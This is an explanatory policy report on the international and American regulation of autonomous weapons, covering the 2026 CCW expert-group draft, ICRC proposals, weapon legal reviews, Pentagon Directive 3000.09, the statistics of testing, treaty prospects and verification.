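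Even a mandatory version would have set no numerical limits. The ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, and argued that they were therefore already so mild that states could not dilute them further. An army could comply by setting a limit of 4 square kilometres and half an hour, or a limit of one province and a month. China still found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive, and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target.

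The United States, by contrast, criticised the draft for requiring only that those responsible for a weapon *can* limit its effects. The American delegation pointed out that this ability is no use unless somebody exercises it. It proposed that people should limit civilian harm "as necessary" under the existing rules on attacks. This wording calls for people to act, but it is also more flexible, since the state using the weapon would judge what was necessary.

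Denmark welcomed the removal of the cap on attacks, while Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked the chair to restore it. Norway conceded that the phrase "scale of operation" covers the number of attacks. That may be right in law, but a government could satisfy a general duty to limit the scale by setting an area and a time, and still let the drone attack everything it classified as a launcher within those limits.

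Limits set before launch do little if the weapon can change them. Suppose the drone finds nothing in its 4 square kilometres and its software extends the search along a road towards the dairy. The December draft would have required human intervention for such a change if it was significant, and expressly covered changes that came from machine learning during the mission. In the final week the chair replaced words such as "significant" with "material", which he considered clearer, but neither word specifies how far along the road the drone may go without human intervention.

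Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate the laws of war. The drone could then extend its own search as long as the extension was lawful, but it would have to assess that itself or rely on an assessment its programmers had made in advance. China worried that the clause would rule out changes that people had reliably authorised beforehand. Belgium thought the clause too loose because it let any human approve a change, even an employee of the manufacturer far from the battle. It asked for the wording "a human operating the system". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to keep the assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission.

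It is unclear whether this clause survived. The magazine 한겨레21 lists it among the deletions. But a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act on its own within mission parameters that a human has authorised, so the clause was still in the text that evening. Delegations may have cut it in the last informal meeting, or they may have changed it so much that the magazine counted it as deleted.

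The December draft asked states to ensure that they could switch a weapon off in good time, or that it would destroy or disable itself. The United States replied that the laws of war set no general time limit on weapons. It suggested borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines, so that users would neutralise a weapon, as far as feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it back. Both remarks are fair about a switch that a person has to operate, but an onboard timer works without a radio link. If a drone flies into jamming, the timer may be the only thing that enforces the half-hour limit.

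### The ICRC's two further demands

The ICRC accepted the elements as a basis for negotiation, but in its August working paper it asked for an addition to each tier. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it wanted states to restrict all others to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The restriction exists because a tank will still be a military target when the weapon arrives, whereas a bus carrying soldiers may have gone back to civilian use. The ICRC says that earlier drafts contained this restriction and cites the December one, but the wording in that draft was "military objects". This is looser, because a government could argue that the bus becomes a military object once soldiers board it.

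The restriction would have forbidden the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, since propane tanks are not military by nature. A ban on targeting people would not have forbidden it. The restriction would still allow the Harpy to hunt air-defence radars and a ship's gun to shoot at missiles. It would not protect people near a lawful target, so the limits on area and time would have to address cases such as a tank parked beside a clinic.

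The American proposal of 1 September would have directed these weapons against all "military objectives", including those that become targets through their use or location. A commander can reasonably object that excluding such targets would rule out a bridge carrying an armoured column or a barn full of rockets, which are as lawful to attack as a tank. But bridges and barns don't move, so a person can select them before launch and send an ordinary guided missile. The exclusion would be a greater handicap against civilian vehicles that fighters have taken over, such as a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, because they move and an army may have no other way to reach them when signals are jammed. They are also the vehicles that a machine is most likely to confuse with those still in civilian use.

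The ICRC's proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or using a target profile that represents people in some other way. The ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The victims might be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A weapon that also kills such soldiers may break the old rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors.

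The formula from the farming example supports the ICRC here. Around a village where 50 civilians per square kilometre come into view each hour, the short mission with the same 2% error rate gives 50 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2 wrongful attacks, compared with 0.008 for launchers. An army could avoid attacking civilians by sending the weapon only to a stretch of front that every civilian has left, but the wounded and the surrendering are protected too. Limits on area and time cannot keep the weapon away from them, because they are most numerous where soldiers are fighting.

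Governments that oppose the ban mostly reject new prohibitions in general. Israel told the group that existing law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, and Türkiye said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. A country under invasion could argue more specifically that enemy infantry are lawful targets, that its own soldiers may be too few to hold the line, and that the shells and mines it would otherwise use cannot recognise a surrender either. This argument is strongest in the evacuated stretch of front and very weak near the village, so it supports an exception for evacuated areas better than it supports having no ban.

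The ICRC was still pressing the point after the review conference, when a 3 December post on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog called on states to revisit the ban urgently. The proposed wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, and would probably cover such mines if they count as autonomous weapons. Governments that recently left that treaty to lay mines along their borders have an obvious reason to refuse.

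## Testing and legal review before use

A commander who limits a drone to 4 square kilometres and half an hour relies on an error rate measured earlier. If that rate is wrong, so is the estimate of harm used to set the limits. Before a weapon enters service, lawyers are supposed to assess whether anyone could use it lawfully, and engineers to test how it behaves.

### What a weapon review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state in the protocol that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. If the weapon would be lawful only in some circumstances, they can approve it with conditions, such as a rule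 against using it in towns.

Reviewers of a rifle examine its ammunition and accuracy, and leave the choice of target to the soldier's training. An autonomous weapon's target profile and confidence threshold partly determine what it attacks, so reviewers must examine those too. A lawyer needs more than a description of the weapon to do this. She needs to know how often it mistakes a milk tanker for a rocket launcher, in what terrain and weather, and what it does when its radio link fails.

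The defence ministry or armed force that wants the weapon normally reviews it too, and the protocol does not oblige it to publish the result. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but outsiders know of regular review procedures in only about twenty. Others may review weapons without disclosing it. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974.

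A state that buys a weapon abroad has the same duty to review it, but may have little evidence beyond the manufacturer's own test figures. Türkiye, a major exporter of drones, told the expert group on 4 September 2026 that nobody should read the elements as requiring "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. A buyer can still demand access in the contract or run its own tests, but a small country may have neither the bargaining power nor the test ranges.

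### Two approvals at the Pentagon

The United States has published an unusually detailed procedure. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding (making it available for operational use).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
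|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
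| Faults | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone will monitor it for changed conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that attack equipment, not people. A ship's gun therefore needs no senior approval for its usual task. The Harpy would need it twice, as would a supervised gun that selected people approaching a base as targets. Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

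The physicist Mark Gubrud thought the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons let through some that needed scrutiny. Gubrud (2015) gave the example of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classified as semi-autonomous even though it could, without contacting a person, search for an enemy fleet and identify the one ship it would attack. The 2023 text partly addresses the objection because it defines a particular flotilla, but not a general class of targets, as a "specific target group". A missile sent after a flotilla that its operators have found is exempt, while one sent to find any warship of a certain class needs approval. But the classification still depends on how the department intends to use the missile, and the department decides that itself.

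Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the directive at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that its approval requirement did not cover early research and field experiments. This is sensible, because reviewing every experiment would waste senior officials' time. But the directive counts a prototype as fielded once soldiers put it to operational use, so a trial against real enemy troops, like the one near Bakhmut, would presumably need approval.

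A more serious gap is the waiver for "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. The officials who conduct the reviews can themselves ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. During a war, a commander can describe almost any new weapon as urgently needed.

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, nevertheless called the review "incredibly rigorous". That may be true, and it could explain why no weapon had been reviewed, because a demanding review could discourage programme managers from proposing such weapons or lead them to design for an exemption. But in 2019 there were no completed reviews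 to judge it by.

### How many clean trials are enough

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work and that unintended attacks will stay at "acceptable levels", but it sets no figure for either. Once someone has chosen an acceptable failure rate, testers can use statistics to work out how much testing is needed to show that a weapon meets that rate.

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

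(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need a run of clean trials so long that a weapon with that rate would complete it only 5% of the time. They therefore set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. After 3,000 such trials, they can say it is below about 1 in 1,000. The 95% means that a weapon that fails once in 1,000 times would get through all 3,000 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that any particular weapon is 95% certain to be safe.

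A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 1 in 630. If engineers then repair the fault, the repaired weapon is a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Even a weapon that fails once in 3,000 uses, a third as often as the standard allows, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than about once in 58,000 uses. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to ask for easy trials.

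Each trial has to give the weapon a real chance to make a mistake. Flying it over 3,000 empty fields doesn't test whether it would attack a milk tanker. Testers also have to say whether they are counting errors per look-alike or per mission. The drone in the farming example encountered 20 look-alikes on its long mission, so if it mistook one look-alike in 1,000 for a target, it would make a wrongful attack about once in 50 such missions.

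Live trials on this scale are often too expensive. In Technology and Society, Cummings put the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile at about $1 million, so 3,000 live shots would cost about $3 billion. Engineers can instead fly the sensor on an aircraft, replay recorded pictures or use a simulator, which makes thousands of trials affordable. But a simulator contains only the difficulties its programmers thought of. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations".

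Networks multiply the testing required because, as Sari notes in EJIL: Talk!, the sensor, software and launcher may differ from one attack to the next. Five sensors, four recognition programs and three launchers make 60 combinations, and testing each 3,000 times would take 180,000 trials. Engineers could test the components separately, but they would have to assume that combining them causes no new faults.

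### Why a good result may not last

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose testers run 100 clean trials at each of 30 sites. If the weapon's errors depend mainly on the site, for instance because of an unusual type of barn, repeating a trial at the same site adds little. The testers then have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. They can rule out regular failures at more than about one site in ten, a much weaker result. Since recognition can get far worse in unfamiliar places, testing at an extra site is usually more useful than running another hundred trials at an old one.

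Weather causes the same problem. If all 3,000 trials were in clear weather, but a tenth of real missions are in snow, where the weapon fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Testers should therefore report a separate failure rate for each set of conditions, so that legal reviewers can forbid use in snow until someone has tested the weapon there.

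An update can make a good test result unreliable even if the conditions stay the same. A model retrained on more pictures may stop confusing tankers with launchers and start confusing buses with them. The directive requires further testing after changes, with automated tools where feasible, to check that critical safety features still work. Repeating old trials on a computer takes little effort and catches many faults. But if engineers use the same recordings after every update, they will gradually fit the software to those recordings, so testers need to withhold some scenes from them.

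A weapon that keeps learning after delivery is even harder to test, because each copy may come to differ from the one that passed the tests and from every other copy. The obvious remedy is to stop the learning before use, collect field data, and retrain and test the model centrally before sending out a new version.

Unlike snow, an enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose a type of camouflage or decoy fools the weapon in one test scene out of 3,000. An enemy who discovers this can use it in every battle, and the failure rate may approach 100%. The directive therefore lists decoys and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries".

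Testers can appoint a separate team to play the enemy and try to deceive the weapon. If the team fails, that is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the team's skill, and no formula converts the result into a failure rate. Testers also need to record the consequences of each deception, because a missile fired at a decoy endangers people if the decoy is next to an occupied house but not if it is in an empty field. A weapon should break off its attack if jamming means it cannot determine whether it is still inside its permitted area, and testers can at least check that it does.

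An army under attack may not have time for all this. If thorough testing takes three months and the enemy changes its decoys every month, the software will be out of date by the time it is fully tested. The directive's requirement that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly is reasonable, but it adds to the problem because each change creates another version to test. A commander could reduce the risk of using software that isn't fully tested by limiting each new version to a small area and short missions at first, then extending both as it continues to work without errors.

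### Certification instead of human control

Cummings, the former fighter pilot who called meaningful human control a possible red herring, proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would certify that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people could in similar circumstances. She also wanted to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that they would have more to lose from certifying a weapon carelessly.

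The Tomahawk already meets her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, because it compares the scene with stored maps and does not rely on machine learning. If a weapon could one day be shown to outperform people against moving targets as well, she thinks armed forces would be obligated to use it.

Testing whether a machine makes fewer errors than people can take fewer trials than proving that it almost never fails. If crews misidentify 5% of targets and a machine misidentifies 3%, testing each on about 1,500 separate scenes gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Armed forces could do much of this testing with recordings.

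Choosing which scenes to test is difficult. Cummings herself wrote in 2019 that engineers "do not know how to test these systems for possible errors". She cited a vision program that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but made mistakes when they were in unusual ones. A bus on its side is a more common sight in a war than on an ordinary road. Engineers can often work out which inputs will break a hand-written rule, but they can seldom do this from the numbers inside a learned model. Testers therefore have to sample, and no sample covers everything a war might produce. Even if the error rate is lower than in 2019, they cannot use it to find the remaining errors.

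Testers could therefore honestly certify only that a weapon outperforms crews under certain conditions. A person would still have to judge whether the circumstances of a particular attack resemble those conditions. That judgement is easy for fixed targets or missiles over open sea, and Cummings's proposal works well there. For vehicles moving among farms, certification should supplement human control rather than replace it.

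### From "adequately predictable" to "can be understood"

The December 2025 draft from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, carry out tests, and review changes with a "significant impact" on the weapon's targeting functions or expected effects. The July 2026 draft went further. According to the ICRC, it provided for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also included traceability and explainability. The word "variable" would have ruled out running every trial at the same site.

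Reliability and predictability are different requirements. A drone that mistakes every tanker parked beside a silo for a launcher is unreliable there, but its error is predictable, so its commander can keep it away from silos. A drone that goes wrong once in 10,000 times for no discoverable reason is reliable, but nobody can predict which attack will go wrong.

In the final week, some delegations objected that the draft used terms that had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told them on 3 September that he had added explanations. He had also changed a duty to ensure that the weapon is understood into a duty to ensure that it *can* be understood, because the first is difficult to ensure. The draft still contained safeguards on reliability and bias, which Armenia welcomed that day.

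The group apparently dropped the phrase "adequately predictable". In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog under the title *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja writes that the group repeatedly considered the phrase but failed to agree on it, and that national policies on military AI also largely avoid the term. When the chair presented the adopted report a few days later, he described a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript, and did not mention predictability. This requirement is weaker, because a state could arguably meet it by producing a clear test report, even if no commander ever read it.

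The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became firmer. In a statement shortly before the adoption, Türkiye listed the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". But Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also said that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the new wording adds little for states that the protocol already binds and nothing for other states.

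States also have to decide which changes call for a new review. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove the word "significant" from the draft because a government could use it to avoid reviewing changes that matter. Without it, though, lawyers might have to review even a corrected spelling mistake in a software menu. The criterion in the December draft was sensibly a change's effect instead of its size. Lowering the confidence threshold changes only one number, but in the example of the 1,000 vehicles, going from the middle threshold to the low one tripled the false alarms. Engineers often can't tell how much a change matters until they test it, so they need to run at least a basic set of tests before anyone decides that a new review is unnecessary.

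### Who checks the testers

In the United States, the military service that wants a weapon also has to test it. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to provide more independent scrutiny. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, and can direct further testing when the weapons' software changes.

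In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant. A staff of 46 can still approve test plans and read reports, but it will struggle to examine thousands of trials of many different weapons, especially if the weapons' software changes every month.

The office approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight, which may not include a cheap drone. The directive's testing rules still apply to that drone, but the service that wants to buy it may be the main judge of its own tests. A working group supports the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons, and it includes representatives of the test office, the lawyers and the technical departments. All its members must be government employees or serving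 military personnel. This rule excludes manufacturers, but also independent engineers whose careers do not depend on the department.

Outsiders can't easily check test results because armed forces have a good reason to keep them secret. A detailed list of conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy cause those failures. A government could let security-cleared experts from outside the service buying the weapon see the full results and publish only whether the weapon met its standard, but the public would then have to trust the experts.

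Governments are also trying to buy military AI faster. UNODA's page on the 2026 meetings describes a SIPRI report on how states are changing their procurement to do this, and notes that states also conduct legal reviews and technical checks during procurement. Faster buying need not weaken those checks. A contract could give reviewers access to the training data and pay for independent trials before the design is final. If the contract specifies only a price and a delivery date, reviewers may receive a finished weapon that the army has already promised to its troops.

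## Limits set by governments and treaties

Most of the American rules on testing and approving autonomous weapons come from a directive that the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite. Congress could put the same rules into a law, and governments could agree on similar ones in a treaty.

| | Who has to agree | Whom it binds | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty under the CCW | All 128 parties, since any of them can object | States that choose to join | A state leaves after a year's notice, or after its current war if that ends later |
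| American law | Both houses of Congress and normally the president | The American armed forces | Congress passes another law |
| Pentagon directive | The department's leadership | The department's own staff | The leadership signs a new version or grants a waiver |

The more people who have to agree to a rule, the harder it is to adopt and, usually, to abandon. But a treaty isn't always the strongest of the three. If the United States didn't join a treaty, an American law would restrict American weapons more than the treaty would, but it wouldn't restrict Russian ones.

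### Why one state can stop the CCW

The CCW is a general convention to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon. They decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody objects. Consensus can produce a ban. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

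A government that opposes a protocol may prefer to block it, even though a protocol binds only the states that join, because a treaty can give a weapon a bad name and make allies reluctant to buy it or fight alongside forces that use it. India told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

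Any state can also hold up the CCW's procedures. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate. The Review Conference a year later never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, blamed a Russian objection to the European Union's speaking rights and said delegations met informally all week as a result.

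On 21 November, the conference endorsed the 2026 elements and gave the expert group two more years. The group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. Its report, due in 2028, will recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Rauf said the decision does not use the word "negotiate", and that Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions".

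*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The ministry has a point, because the group's task is now to write an instrument, whereas its previous mandate covered only the elements of one. But the group will have 20 days of formal meetings to write it, compared with 30 for the elements, and every state that objected to a binding text this year can object again in 2028.

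### What governments want, and why

The United States wants a non-binding text. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that governments could update such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a first version by the end of 2029. *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported much the same idea five years earlier, and Breaking Defense (2023) described an American fear that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it.

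The argument about speed is good, since ratifying a treaty can take years, but it is weaker as an objection to having any treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts technical details in annexes that its members can amend by a simpler procedure, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. States also already have a non-binding text, the 2026 elements, which the United States can apply immediately.

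Russia holds that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In September, it called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has good reason to prefer the CCW because it can block new rules there.

China's position is less clear. Its delegation told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the convention, but did not say whether those rules should be binding. China abstained in the UN vote in October. If it still defines "unacceptable" weapons as narrowly as it did in 2022, it could accept a binding ban on them without giving anything up.

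Britain, France and Germany all want the work to stay in the CCW, but they disagree on how far it should go. France and Germany, but not Britain, were among the 44 states behind the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), which treated the draft elements as a sufficient basis for negotiations. In September 2026 France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, though it would accept whatever could win consensus. It also listed unfinished work on reviewing modified weapons, testing them and putting accountability into practice. Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument". Britain asked for a mandate with broad support that drew on legal, military and technical expertise, and did not call for a treaty. This flexibility helped to produce a decision in November, but it may also have led opponents of a treaty to believe that they could hold out without losing much.

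Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle their remaining differences while negotiating. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would resolve none of these differences, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama said that if the group was only going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days.

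Experience supports Austria on one point, because the deletions in the expert group's final week came after years of discussion. More discussion would not necessarily have revealed the objections sooner. Belgium had warned earlier in the year against a "consensus spree" of deletions, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. But a negotiating mandate would not have removed the veto, so the seven states might have had the same argument in 2027 over a differently titled text.

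The ICRC attends as an observer and cannot vote. In September, its delegate stressed that the expert group had finished its job. The ICRC wants negotiators to take up bans on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons, both of which are missing from the elements. After the conference, it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to the legal news service Jurist.

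### What 163, 130, 98 and 76 measure

Supporters of a treaty cite several numbers, which count different things.

| States | Who counted | What a state did to be included |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, October 2026 | Voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiating an instrument |
| 130 | Automated Decision Research, by September 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some time |
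| 98 | Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument, or was open to negotiating one |
| 76 | Automated Decision Research, by September 2026 | Supported negotiations based on the expert group's text |

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and nine states abstained. The committee decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, which is non-binding. The CCW has 128 parties, at least five of which did not vote for the resolution, so at least 40 of the 163 states that did are outside the convention and have no say in it.

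The number of states voting for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed in three years. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives 164 votes in favour in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives 156 in 2025. Yet the resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views, while the latest asks for a move to negotiations. Support has therefore held up better than the totals suggest, except from the United States, where it matters most. The United States neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution, but it voted against the one in 2026. India, by contrast, voted against the resolution in 2023 but was not among the five states that did so in 2026.

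Stop Killer Robots published the figure of 98 halfway through the Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same count as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. A government open to negotiating may still reject the result, so 98 is an upper estimate of firm support at the conference.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains the narrowest count, 76 states, of which 70 belong to the CCW and form a majority of its parties. However, these states endorsed versions of the text from before the final week's deletions, and some have never said that they want the result to be binding. Among the 26 countries that spoke most at the March session, the same organisation found 13 in favour of a binding instrument, eight not in favour and five undeclared.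 Support among these countries is much less one-sided than in the UN vote.

In the CCW, one objection outweighs all these numbers. They are more useful for estimating who might come to a negotiation held somewhere else.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments have twice before negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW. When its parties tightened the rules on landmines in 1996 but did not agree to a ban, Canada invited willing states to negotiate one on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. When the CCW's parties failed to agree on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, Norway began the Oslo Process, which led to a ban in 2008. Both negotiations allowed a large majority to decide. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

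A third precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference, so its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. States could do the same with an instrument on autonomous weapons if the expert group writes a good one and a few governments refuse it. Panama suggested staying within the CCW and exploring its Article 8, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The conference would probably still adopt the protocol by consensus, so objecting governments could not stop negotiations from starting but could still block the result.

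A treaty does not legally bind a state that stays out, but it can still influence that state's behaviour, mostly through trade and reputation. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. That influence weakened in wartime. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States sent Ukraine some from its stocks in 2023. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2025. The convention's *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) still counted 112 member states, but most of the armies likely to use the weapon belong to states outside the convention.

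Singapore told the September meeting that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities were not party to it. South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan, which has dangerous neighbours, and leave the weapons around it unregulated.

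How much a country risks by joining a treaty that the main producers reject depends on what the treaty forbids. A country that gave up every autonomous weapon while its neighbour kept them might lose ships to missiles that its crews were too slow to stop. A country that gave up only weapons that hunt people could keep its ship defences and radar-hunting drones, and would lose much less if its neighbour refused to join. A narrow treaty is therefore easier to justify without the main producers than a broad one. It would also interfere less with allies who fight together. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to take part in joint operations with states that still use the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause that also covered shared data. Otherwise, a German radar operator might break the treaty by sending tracking data to an American launcher.

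Rauf thinks that an equivalent of the Oslo Process will depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the governments that favour a treaty are willing to act. If they wait, armies will buy more of these weapons and become less willing to give them up. If they left now, they would have to explain why they had abandoned a process they had just agreed to. They could avoid the choice by drafting a treaty among themselves while the CCW continues its work, which would also show the objectors that a veto in Geneva might not prevent a treaty.

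### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Inspectors can count missiles and watch a state destroy its landmines, but they would find it much harder to check whether a person approves each attack. Suppose a country declares 1,000 drones that recognise vehicles by themselves but wait for an operator's permission to strike. That requirement may depend on a single setting. Engineers could change the setting on every drone the night after the inspectors leave and change it back before the next visit, and the drones would look the same throughout.

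A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code computed from the whole program that changes if anyone alters any part of it. Investigators who later recovered a drone from a battlefield could compute the code again and compare the two, which would reveal a swapped program without publishing the original. But someone trusted would have to examine the original first, since a program with a hidden autonomous mode also has a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint would also have to cover the setting, and the enemy would have to recover a drone in readable condition.

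Records of each attack are another possibility, if the weapon transmits them before it explodes and the state agrees to show them to someone outside it. Few armies would hand over records that reveal what their sensors can detect.

Some rules are easier to check because they apply to the weapon's hardware. A one-way drone with no antenna or fibre-optic cable, like the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, cannot have an operator in the loop. Inspectors could check the size limit that Russell's group discussed by weighing the weapon and measuring its explosive. Limits on area and bans on certain target profiles are harder to check because they exist only in software. Negotiators may therefore be tempted to choose limits they can measure, but a weight limit would have allowed large autonomous weapons to target people.

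States accept some rules of war that have no inspectors, such as the protocol on blinding lasers and the duty to spare civilians. They do so because the rules are worth having even if some violations go undetected, and because wreckage, witnesses and defectors reveal others. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can fairly point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years. The temptation to cheat is likely to be stronger with autonomous weapons than with blinding lasers, because the jamming of radio links is an urgent military problem and autonomy solves it. But a force that kept hitting moving vehicles under heavy jamming would struggle to explain how its operators had approved every strike.

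### What the Senate committee approved

A national law avoids some of these difficulties, because a legislature can demand documents from its own armed forces and refuse to pay for a weapon. In the United States, several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI in the spring of 2026, after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which included rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes these rules.

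The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority on the committee accepted it. It would turn the directive's review process into law and keep the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but with more detail about what that involves:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene or stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
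- The weapon's controllers must receive adequate data to monitor it.
- The armed forces must keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

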